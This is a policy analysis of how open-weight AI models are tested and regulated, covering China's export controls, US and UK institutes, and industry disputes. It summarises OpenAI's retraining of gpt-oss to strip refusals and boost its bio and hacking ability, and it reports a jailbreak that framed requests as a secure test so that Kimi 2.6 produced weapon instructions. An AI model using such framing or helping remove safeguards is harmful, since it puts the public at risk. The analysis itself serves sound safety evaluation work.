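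"Approval" is probably too strong a word, because the licensing rules were still a draft and the registration then in force was only a filing. Yuyuantantian mentioned other procedures, but neither news report explains them, names the models or mentions any test of the models' abilities. If the post is accurate, two established companies completed the paperwork in less than a week. This is little evidence of how officials would treat a smaller company or a model they considered dangerous.

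It also isn't clear why the two companies registered. Neither had a model on ChinaTalk's list of models above two trillion parameters, and no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. They may have registered because of a high ranking, a larger unreleased model or another technology covered by the rules. They may also have registered as a precaution, since each exporter has to judge its own case and the limits of the rules are unclear.

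Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence of how registration affects open releases. It is well above the size threshold, and Moonshot published its weights in November, while the requirement was in force. On 21 November, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (People's Daily, 2026) presented it as the world's largest open-source model and as part of China's success in the field, without mentioning registration. Moonshot either registered the release without much delay or decided that it didn't have to. The case is weak evidence of how much risk officials tolerate, because Moonshot had already reduced the model's hacking abilities.

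### Development and security

MOFCOM says it added AI to the catalogue for two reasons. The first is to keep the technology safe and under human control. The ministry warns that terrorists or other malicious groups could use AI-generated malware against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. The second reason is to encourage open source and international cooperation, which is its reason for the automatic licences.

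Chinese policy has long paired development with security. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traces the pairing to a 2014 statement by President Xi Jinping that each depends on the other. China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving the two equal emphasis. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for open source and sharing, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims, though some observers took the speech as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk.

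The government had strong reasons to let releases continue. Open models have spread Chinese technology around the world. People's Daily cites an industry ministry count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, and gives the example of SEA-LION, a language model for South-East Asia developed in Singapore from Alibaba's Qwen. Open models have also helped start-ups attract investment and staff. They let customers supply their own computing power, which matters because American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips.

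Webster inferred that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably dangerous, since they could have stopped the releases. He also doubted that fear of dissidents using open models would lead to a crackdown, because people in China must verify their identity to use the main online platforms, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible trigger. Two months later, MOFCOM cited that threat to justify the controls.

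Several government bodies help shape China's controls on model exports. MOFCOM and the science ministry issued the draft catalogue revision, and MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control received the public comments, according to ITHome's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》，增列部分人工智能、生物医药、光伏技术* (2026). MOFCOM says it also consulted the ministries that oversee the affected industries, research institutes and major companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems and that the national standards body is drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. These bodies may weigh openness and control differently, and a company that satisfies MOFCOM may still have to satisfy the others.

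### A security check, a lever or a census

MOFCOM presents the controls mainly as a security measure and calls the revision routine. The bans on malware generators and on agents for sensitive government systems support this account. The tests for large models support it less well, because they don't measure whether a model can complete a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. MOFCOM's explanation also doesn't mention testing a model before granting a licence. A model ranked among the world's ten safest would apparently need a licence, so a high safety ranking could count against its developer. The draft also doesn't consider marginal risk, so a two-trillion-parameter model would need a licence even if smaller models with the same capabilities were already public.

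Others see the controls as a way to keep valuable technology in China and gain influence abroad. ChinaTalk notes that most recent additions to the catalogue are technologies in which China dominates world production, such as the processing of rare earths, magnets and battery materials. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, argues that China has moved from worrying about foreign restrictions to protecting its own assets, and that the controls give it leverage against American limits on semiconductors. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment rules have pushed Chinese companies to move abroad, citing an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and took its staff and technology to the United States.

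The registration rules for changes of ownership fit this explanation well. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence in future. MOFCOM has also promised easier exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, so access to Chinese technology could become a reward for joining. In July, 29 countries signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai.

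The draft, though, would give China much more leverage through company sales and private transfers than through open weights. China can't withdraw a model that foreign users have already downloaded, and the promise of automatic licences makes it harder to threaten to withhold the next one. It could still make that threat if the final rules gave officials grounds to refuse or delay an open release.

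ChinaTalk's own explanation is that Beijing requires registration to get better data before deciding what to license. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with a temporary registration system. MOFCOM says that registration will help it understand the demand for technology exports, manage them better and guard against possible risks. ChinaTalk's explanation best fits the current rules, because registration collects information without requiring approval. The data may be incomplete, since companies decide for themselves whether to register and may disagree about what counts as a top-ten ranking. Even so, before the weights are public, MOFCOM could learn which companies plan to publish large models. American and British testers can learn this in advance only if the developer tells them.

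## What developers test before release and what agencies ask for

Chinese officials can learn through registration that a large model is coming, but not how dangerous it is. The developer can find out much more easily, because it has the weights before anyone else and can test them as it likes. Developers test mainly to decide whether they can release a model under their own safety policies. Agencies want to know how much the release would add to the risks their country already faces, and a model that satisfies its developer's policy can still add to them by giving criminals something they did not have.

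### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently a model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates describe only the published version, which attackers can retrain. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, retrained gpt-oss-120b to be harmful before the company released it and measured the result, an approach they called malicious fine-tuning.

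They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earns rewards. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They also trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

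The biology copy was trained to search the web and was also trained on specialist material, including laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors generated by o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. The table below compares it with human experts, a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
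|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About level with all three |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | Within about a point | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

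OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, and OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss also fell short of "High".

Training for hacking achieved little, as the hacking copy practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and still scored three points below o3 on a separate professional-level set. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Removing refusals didn't help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker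 could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention. These results are for models from mid-2025. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network.

The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what other open-weight models could already do, because the researchers did not retrain those models or give them the same tools. It may also understate what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss, because the training sets were small, the agent programs were simple, and the researchers did not add back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

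That last omission may not matter much. OpenAI had cut several biology data sets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. The cut had apparently not made gpt-oss much safer, so an attacker might not gain much by reversing it.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, which is close to the question an agency would ask. At first it mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the retrained model generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the tests were under way. Both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that its release was unlikely to advance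 those abilities significantly.

TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025 and that OpenAI announced the next day that it would delay its own model indefinitely to run more safety tests. The same weights would have added more to what people could already download if OpenAI had released them in early July, so waiting lowered their marginal risk without any change to the model. Wallace and colleagues saw a danger in relying on marginal risk alone and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

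### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They received an early draft of the study, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

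METR (2025) made 17 of those recommendations, within limits that OpenAI had set. Each had to concern catastrophic risk and be something OpenAI could do in 14 business days with data it could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. It also excluded from the review the possibility that a richer organisation would improve the model and publish the result. This is a serious gap for an open-weight model, because the most dangerous version may come from someone with no bad intentions. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the improved version, which criminals with little money could then download.

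The review improved the tests. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI reran all of them on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training data that resembled the test more closely, which made the attempt to draw out the model's full ability more convincing.

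METR had less success when it asked what score would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. OpenAI replied that the decision was holistic, and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the level OpenAI considered dangerous. The distance may have been small, because OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

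METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but that it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study because OpenAI considered drafts confidential.

### Decisions at Moonshot, Tencent, Z.ai and Alibaba

OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become before releasing the model. Moonshot instead tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from the text used midway through training and from the reinforcement learning tasks, while preserving the model's general programming skills.

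On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but The Indian Express reports that it still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

The comparison is a sensible way to measure the effect of the filtering, but it doesn't show how much risk the release added, because nobody outside Moonshot could use the unfiltered version. An agency would want to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with models that people could already download, such as GLM-5.3. It would also want to retrain the model on hacking tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to see how much of the lost ability came back.

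Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, a company that trails them by several months could publish its best model every time and still meet that aim. If it includes only open-weight models, the aim is much stricter, because Moonshot could not publish a model that is better at hacking than every open-weight model already available.

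Tencent filtered the training data for Hy4, which it released on 4 November 2026, to limit the cybersecurity content to defensive material. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing among the subjects Tencent removed. This also makes the model less useful to defenders, because penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and analysts use reverse engineering to work out what malware does. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of doing real harm.

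The government's October proposal to restrict AI exports can't fully explain the Chinese companies' reductions, which Ding and Anderson describe as following it. Z.ai had already delayed GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the proposal appeared, too soon to have filtered the data and trained a model of that size in response, though the company may have known the proposal was coming.

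Z.ai took a different approach. It used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 but gave it much more practice on varied tasks, and its cyber abilities improved faster than the company expected. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai wanted developers of open-source software and small security teams to have such tools, instead of leaving them to a few closed-model companies. Z.ai published these scores, with Mythos 5 for comparison:

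| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

Besides holding back the weights for two weeks, Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. It could not enforce this limit on downloaded copies.

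The more lasting part of Z.ai's preparation was probably its search for software flaws to fix. A fix protects people whichever model an attacker uses, and editing a model's weights can't undo it. Working with Chinese security teams, Z.ai found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

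But two weeks is a short time to fix so many flaws. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that only 53 of the findings were public when Z.ai announced the model, and that the company was still notifying the affected projects. GLM-5.3 had already shown it could help find any of these flaws that were still unfixed when its weights came out.

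Alibaba did not release the weights of its flagship model, Qwen4-Max. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports that the model was released on 16 November 2026 only through an API, and that Alibaba promised smaller open-weight models without giving a date. Of the four companies' decisions, this one gives the developer the most control. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba had improved the model's security measures after incidents that raised concern about open-weight models.

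Safety may not have been the main reason, though. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces Alibaba's move towards closed flagships to Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and connects it with the company's target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. A company that sells access to its best model has a commercial reason to withhold the weights, whether or not they are dangerous. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how much risk Alibaba would accept in an open release.

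### What developers leave unpublished

Z.ai disclosed more about GLM-5.3 than it had about GLM-5.2. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI listed Z.ai's own results alongside the official ones. As of June, Z.ai had published scores for coding but none for cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, all of which CAISI tested.

Z.ai later published an ExploitBench score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, close to the 24% in the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. This is some reason to trust the company's measurements of ability. But scores on hacking tests also help sell a model to security teams, and a developer has less commercial reason to publish how easily people can get past its safeguards.

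In the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation methods were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed "proportional evaluation" approaches and checked developers' practice against four of them (PE1 to PE4). Of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four, and most met none.

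This finding doesn't mean that 36 families were dangerous, because a weak model may be harmless even if nobody has tested it properly. The review also ended before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out, so it can't show whether the Chinese companies' recent caution has improved their testing.

Some information about Chinese models has become harder to find. Colville, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute analyst, writes that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai listed the vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3 on its website, but later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. China's rules control how companies disclose such flaws and require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Chinese officials may therefore know much more about a model's record than foreign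 agencies do.

### How the demands compare

The table compares developers' usual position with those of the British and American testing institutes and the EU's AI Office. The European column covers models with systemic risk.

| | Developer | CAISI and AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model acceptable under our policy? | What can it do, and how does it compare with other models? | Has the provider assessed and reduced systemic risk? |
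| Tests | Any it chooses; few developers report retraining a model for harm | Mainly cyber, with some tests of general ability and safeguards | The provider's own, including simulated attacks; the office can add others |
| Access | Weights, training data and staff | What the developer grants before release; the weights afterwards | Documents and model access, on demand |
| Time | As long as it is willing to wait | One week for the early Kimi K3 test; about three weeks for GLM-5.2 | The provider must assess risk before release, but needs no approval |
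| Baseline | Its own earlier models, rivals' models or an unfiltered version | Leading closed and open-weight models | The most advanced models |
| What the public sees | What the developer decides to publish | Main results and methods, though some tests stay private | Not necessarily the documents the office receives |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | It can order restriction or withdrawal, but cannot recall downloaded copies |

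The developer has the best access to the model and decides whether to release it, but also has the strongest commercial interest in doing so. CAISI and AISI have less at stake in the release, but they had no chance to retrain Kimi K3 before publication, whereas OpenAI could spend as much as it liked on retraining gpt-oss.

AISI recommends full-access audits, which would combine an outsider's judgement with the kind of test OpenAI ran. METR only commented on OpenAI's method and results, and did not retrain the model itself.

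Developers and agencies may also use the same scores differently. A developer may be satisfied that its model is no more dangerous than a rival's, while an agency may still want the scores so it can warn hospitals or software companies about what attackers can now do.

### Objections to wider testing

The burden of testing is one reason for developers to resist further demands. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* lists computing power, development work and disruption to a company's systems or release plans. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a computing budget of at least $1 million. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so matching that budget would cost Z.ai about 1% of its annual revenue for each model it tested. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about ten weeks apart or less. A large company can afford this, but a university group or small start-up probably can't.

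*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should weigh what an evaluation would reveal about risk against the burden it imposes. The paper covers the duty the EU places on providers of the most advanced models, but the principle suits open-weight models too. An agency could start with cheap tests of ability and ask for malicious fine-tuning tests only if the model did well. It can also pay for some tests itself, as CAISI did when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

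Developers may worry more about delay than about the cost of testing, because a model can lose its lead in a few weeks. The early assessment of Kimi K3 did not delay its release, but retraining a model and testing it again would be hard to do in a week. Even though OpenAI controlled its own schedule, it limited METR to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days.

Developers also keep some information secret because testers who see the training data or methods could leak them to a competitor, and a detailed account of malicious fine-tuning could help attackers. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their method and did not publish the retrained weights. Developers have less reason to fear theft of the weights themselves, because they are about to release them. A developer could let an auditor retrain a model without revealing how it was built.

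Another objection is that testing before release suits closed models better. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that the developer of a closed model controls a specific model and its safeguards, so reviewers can examine a defined product, whereas an open-weight model "begins a different life once published". *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) takes the opposite view and notes that American start-ups and larger companies widely use the Chinese models that the review leaves out. OpenAI's study partly answers the objection because it tested some of the changes an attacker might make, though it could not cover them all.

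The hardest objection to answer is that careful developers pay for tests that their competitors skip. RAND's findings suggest that this happens often. Official testing after release reduces the advantage of skipping, because CAISI can download a model and publish its weaknesses whether or not the developer cooperates. The EU goes further by requiring all developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but this depends on whether the AI Office can enforce the requirement.

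## Where agencies and developers have cooperated and disagreed

Government testers need developers' cooperation to study closed models and to retrain open-weight models before release. Closed-model companies have cooperated with the American and British institutes under agreements. There is much less evidence that open-weight developers have done the same, and in 2026 companies, agencies and politicians argued publicly about whether those developers should have to.

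### Access by agreement

In August 2024, NIST announced agreements between the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would work with AISI to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were voluntary, and the companies still decided when to release their models. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

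Developers have acted on agencies' findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the computer systems the agent could access. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and because it ran the system itself, the fix protected every user.

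Tests of open-weight models also depend on help from the developers of closed models. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models whose system-level safeguards were off. The institutes probably could not have turned those safeguards off without the companies' help. If a company stopped cooperating, the institutes could test only the public version of its models, with safeguards on, and would know less about how far open-weight models trailed the frontier.

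For that assessment, the institutes used AISI's simulated company network and a statistical model of the kind CAISI uses, and they published joint conclusions. They don't say which institute ran each test or what confidential information they exchanged.

The institutes also don't explain how they got access to Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot may have helped them, or they may have used the online service like any other customer. Three months later, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was responding to the institutes.

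OpenAI let outsiders review its tests of gpt-oss before publishing the weights, but the three reviewers it named were private parties. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. There is no documented case of a developer giving a government institute early access to the weights of gpt-oss, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, or changing one of these models because of an official finding.

Private testers have also had trouble getting responses from developers. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by presenting the setting as a secure test environment. The model then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot about the jailbreak but had not heard back, and Moonshot did not answer CBS News either.

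### The July 2026 letter

Kimi K3's launch on 16 July made open weights a political issue in Washington. Officials were considering sanctions on Chinese developers, and some reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. They argued that a ban would weaken American start-ups and leave the largest AI companies with a monopoly.

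Larger companies followed two days later with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Microsoft. On the day it was published, it had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By the next day it had 32, including OpenAI (Xinhua, 2026, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*). The number later passed 70, and a list from August has about 270 names, including Google and Mistral.

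The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and modified copies are hard to trace. Their main argument against prohibition is that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability, and closed models may refuse to help them. One signatory, Hugging Face, had just run into such refusals when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. The signatories add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them would expose many organisations to the same failure.

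They also compare open weights with open-source software, where many people can look for flaws and fix them. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. A company that uses an open-source program wants the latest security patch and will install it, but a criminal who uses an open-weight model has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses more requests.

The letter's signatories call for rigorous evaluation and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". But they want protections to respond to harms that have already been demonstrated, which may be too late once weights have been released. Although OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all publish weights, the letter contains no promise to give public bodies early access to them.

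Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that this could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Microsoft and the other cloud companies on the list rent out the computers that run such models. DoorDash, a food delivery company that signed, uses Chinese open-weight models and would have to replace them under a ban.

OpenAI's interests are more mixed, since it sells closed models and also publishes open ones. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reported that OpenAI was said to be lobbying against open weights even after it signed. OpenAI's public position is consistent with the letter, though. A spokesperson told Axios that China's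 progress was no argument against openness and called for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly.

### Amodei's case for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in June for the government to go beyond President Trump's voluntary review. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. Anthropic did not sign the July letter, and critics accused it of wanting open models banned. Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban.

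He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would also not stop an authoritarian government from using a powerful model it had trained in secret, the risk that worries him most. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against the large-scale copying of American models, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

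Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants pre-release tests to settle such questions.

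The same test could affect open and closed models very differently. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model are equally good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The closed developer might pass because of system-level safeguards, which the open-weight developer can't rely on. If passing depends on what users could do with the model, a mandatory test might in practice ban the most capable open-weight models. Amodei leaves open whether developers can reduce the risk, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising approach.

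Tests in one country would also not cover models published in another. Amodei acknowledges this and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they threaten China too. His argument for testing is convincing where a government has authority over the developer, but international cooperation would be harder to achieve than a domestic law.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in Dario Amodei's proposals. It sells closed models, and limits on chips and copying would slow its Chinese competitors. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamstring those competitors. Other critics worry that safety rules would make it harder for small companies to compete. But Amodei opposes a ban on open models, the measure that would protect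 Anthropic most directly, and the tests he proposes would apply to Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic has also supported stricter rules than OpenAI has. It endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, required public reports, and allowed the state to sue. The version that OpenAI endorsed in July had none of these provisions, Axios reports. Both companies consider powerful open weights risky, but they disagree about how much outside control developers should accept.

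### Meta and the European code of practice

A year earlier, on 18 July 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission had received the final code eight days before. Kaplan argued that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act, and would slow the development of advanced models in Europe.

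The complaint is reasonable, because a company that signs a voluntary code stricter than the law may take on duties that legislators never approved. Developers of open weights have more reason to worry about this, since they can't control what others do with a model after release. But publishing open weights did not by itself stop Mistral or OpenAI from signing the code, and OpenAI published gpt-oss within weeks of signing.

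Meta broke no rule by refusing to sign the code. But the Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 whether or not a company had signed, so Meta had to show compliance another way. The AI Office can enforce the Act against both signatories and non-signatories, and the Commission warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

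Kaplan's objection is partly legal, and a court could decide whether a particular demand goes beyond the Act. It also raises the political question of whether Europe should accept slower development in return for more checks, which depends on priorities. Meta had a commercial interest in fewer checks.

### The September advisory on copied abilities

The dispute in the United States concerns Chinese companies' methods as well as their releases. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, accused six Chinese developers of using American models to train their own. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

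Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. For example, a developer might send a strong model thousands of programming problems and then train its own model on the answers. The agencies call this legitimate in general, but say the six companies collected billions of tokens while evading access restrictions. The companies allegedly used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and shared subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

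The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, among the models it used. The dates or the list may be wrong. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download without evading any restrictions. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the specific claims less reliable. China has rejected accusations of this kind.

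The agencies asked American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The last measure could also affect evaluators, because someone who sends thousands of difficult, automated requests to test a model may look much like a distiller. Altered answers would then lower the closed model's score. CAISI can avoid this by telling the developer about its tests, but a university researcher might not know that the answers had been altered.

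Whether the companies copied American models on this scale is a factual question, but law and values both bear on whether to treat the practice as theft or as a breach of a service's terms. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, has called it a form of intellectual property theft. The signatories of the July letter want narrow legal remedies, because broad ones could affect a common research technique. Advocates quoted by Axios fear that such measures could restrict open-weight models that developers built independently.

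The advisory doesn't show whether open weights are dangerous, because an American developer would have the same complaint if a Chinese company distilled its model and kept the result closed.

### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives published the results of an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, led the inquiry. It began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The inquiry later included DoorDash, and all three companies gave the committees documents, written answers and briefings. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted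 officials, researchers, cybersecurity executives and developers of advanced models.

The joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, has five findings:

- American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
- They choose the models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and American open-weight models don't match them on price and performance.
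- Much of the apparent Chinese progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.
- China is deliberately using open weights to make other countries dependent on it.
- The risks are growing with the models' abilities, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

There is good evidence that companies use the models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as both companies confirmed to the committees. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) cites OpenRouter figures showing that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American token requests in August. That figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines, so it doesn't measure total use.

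The evidence on price is less complete. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, but the committees did not estimate the cost of running an open-weight model privately. Price per token is also a poor measure of the cost of finishing a task, because one model may need far more tokens than another.

The evidence that using the models harmed these companies is much weaker. The committees did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data at any of the three, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren calls their account of the risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system could have hidden security problems. The warning that ordinary tests may miss a problem justifies developing better tests but isn't evidence that the problem exists.

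DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks the files against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if someone alters a file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one DoorDash expected, but not that the original developer made the model safe, so the restrictions on what the model can do are more important.

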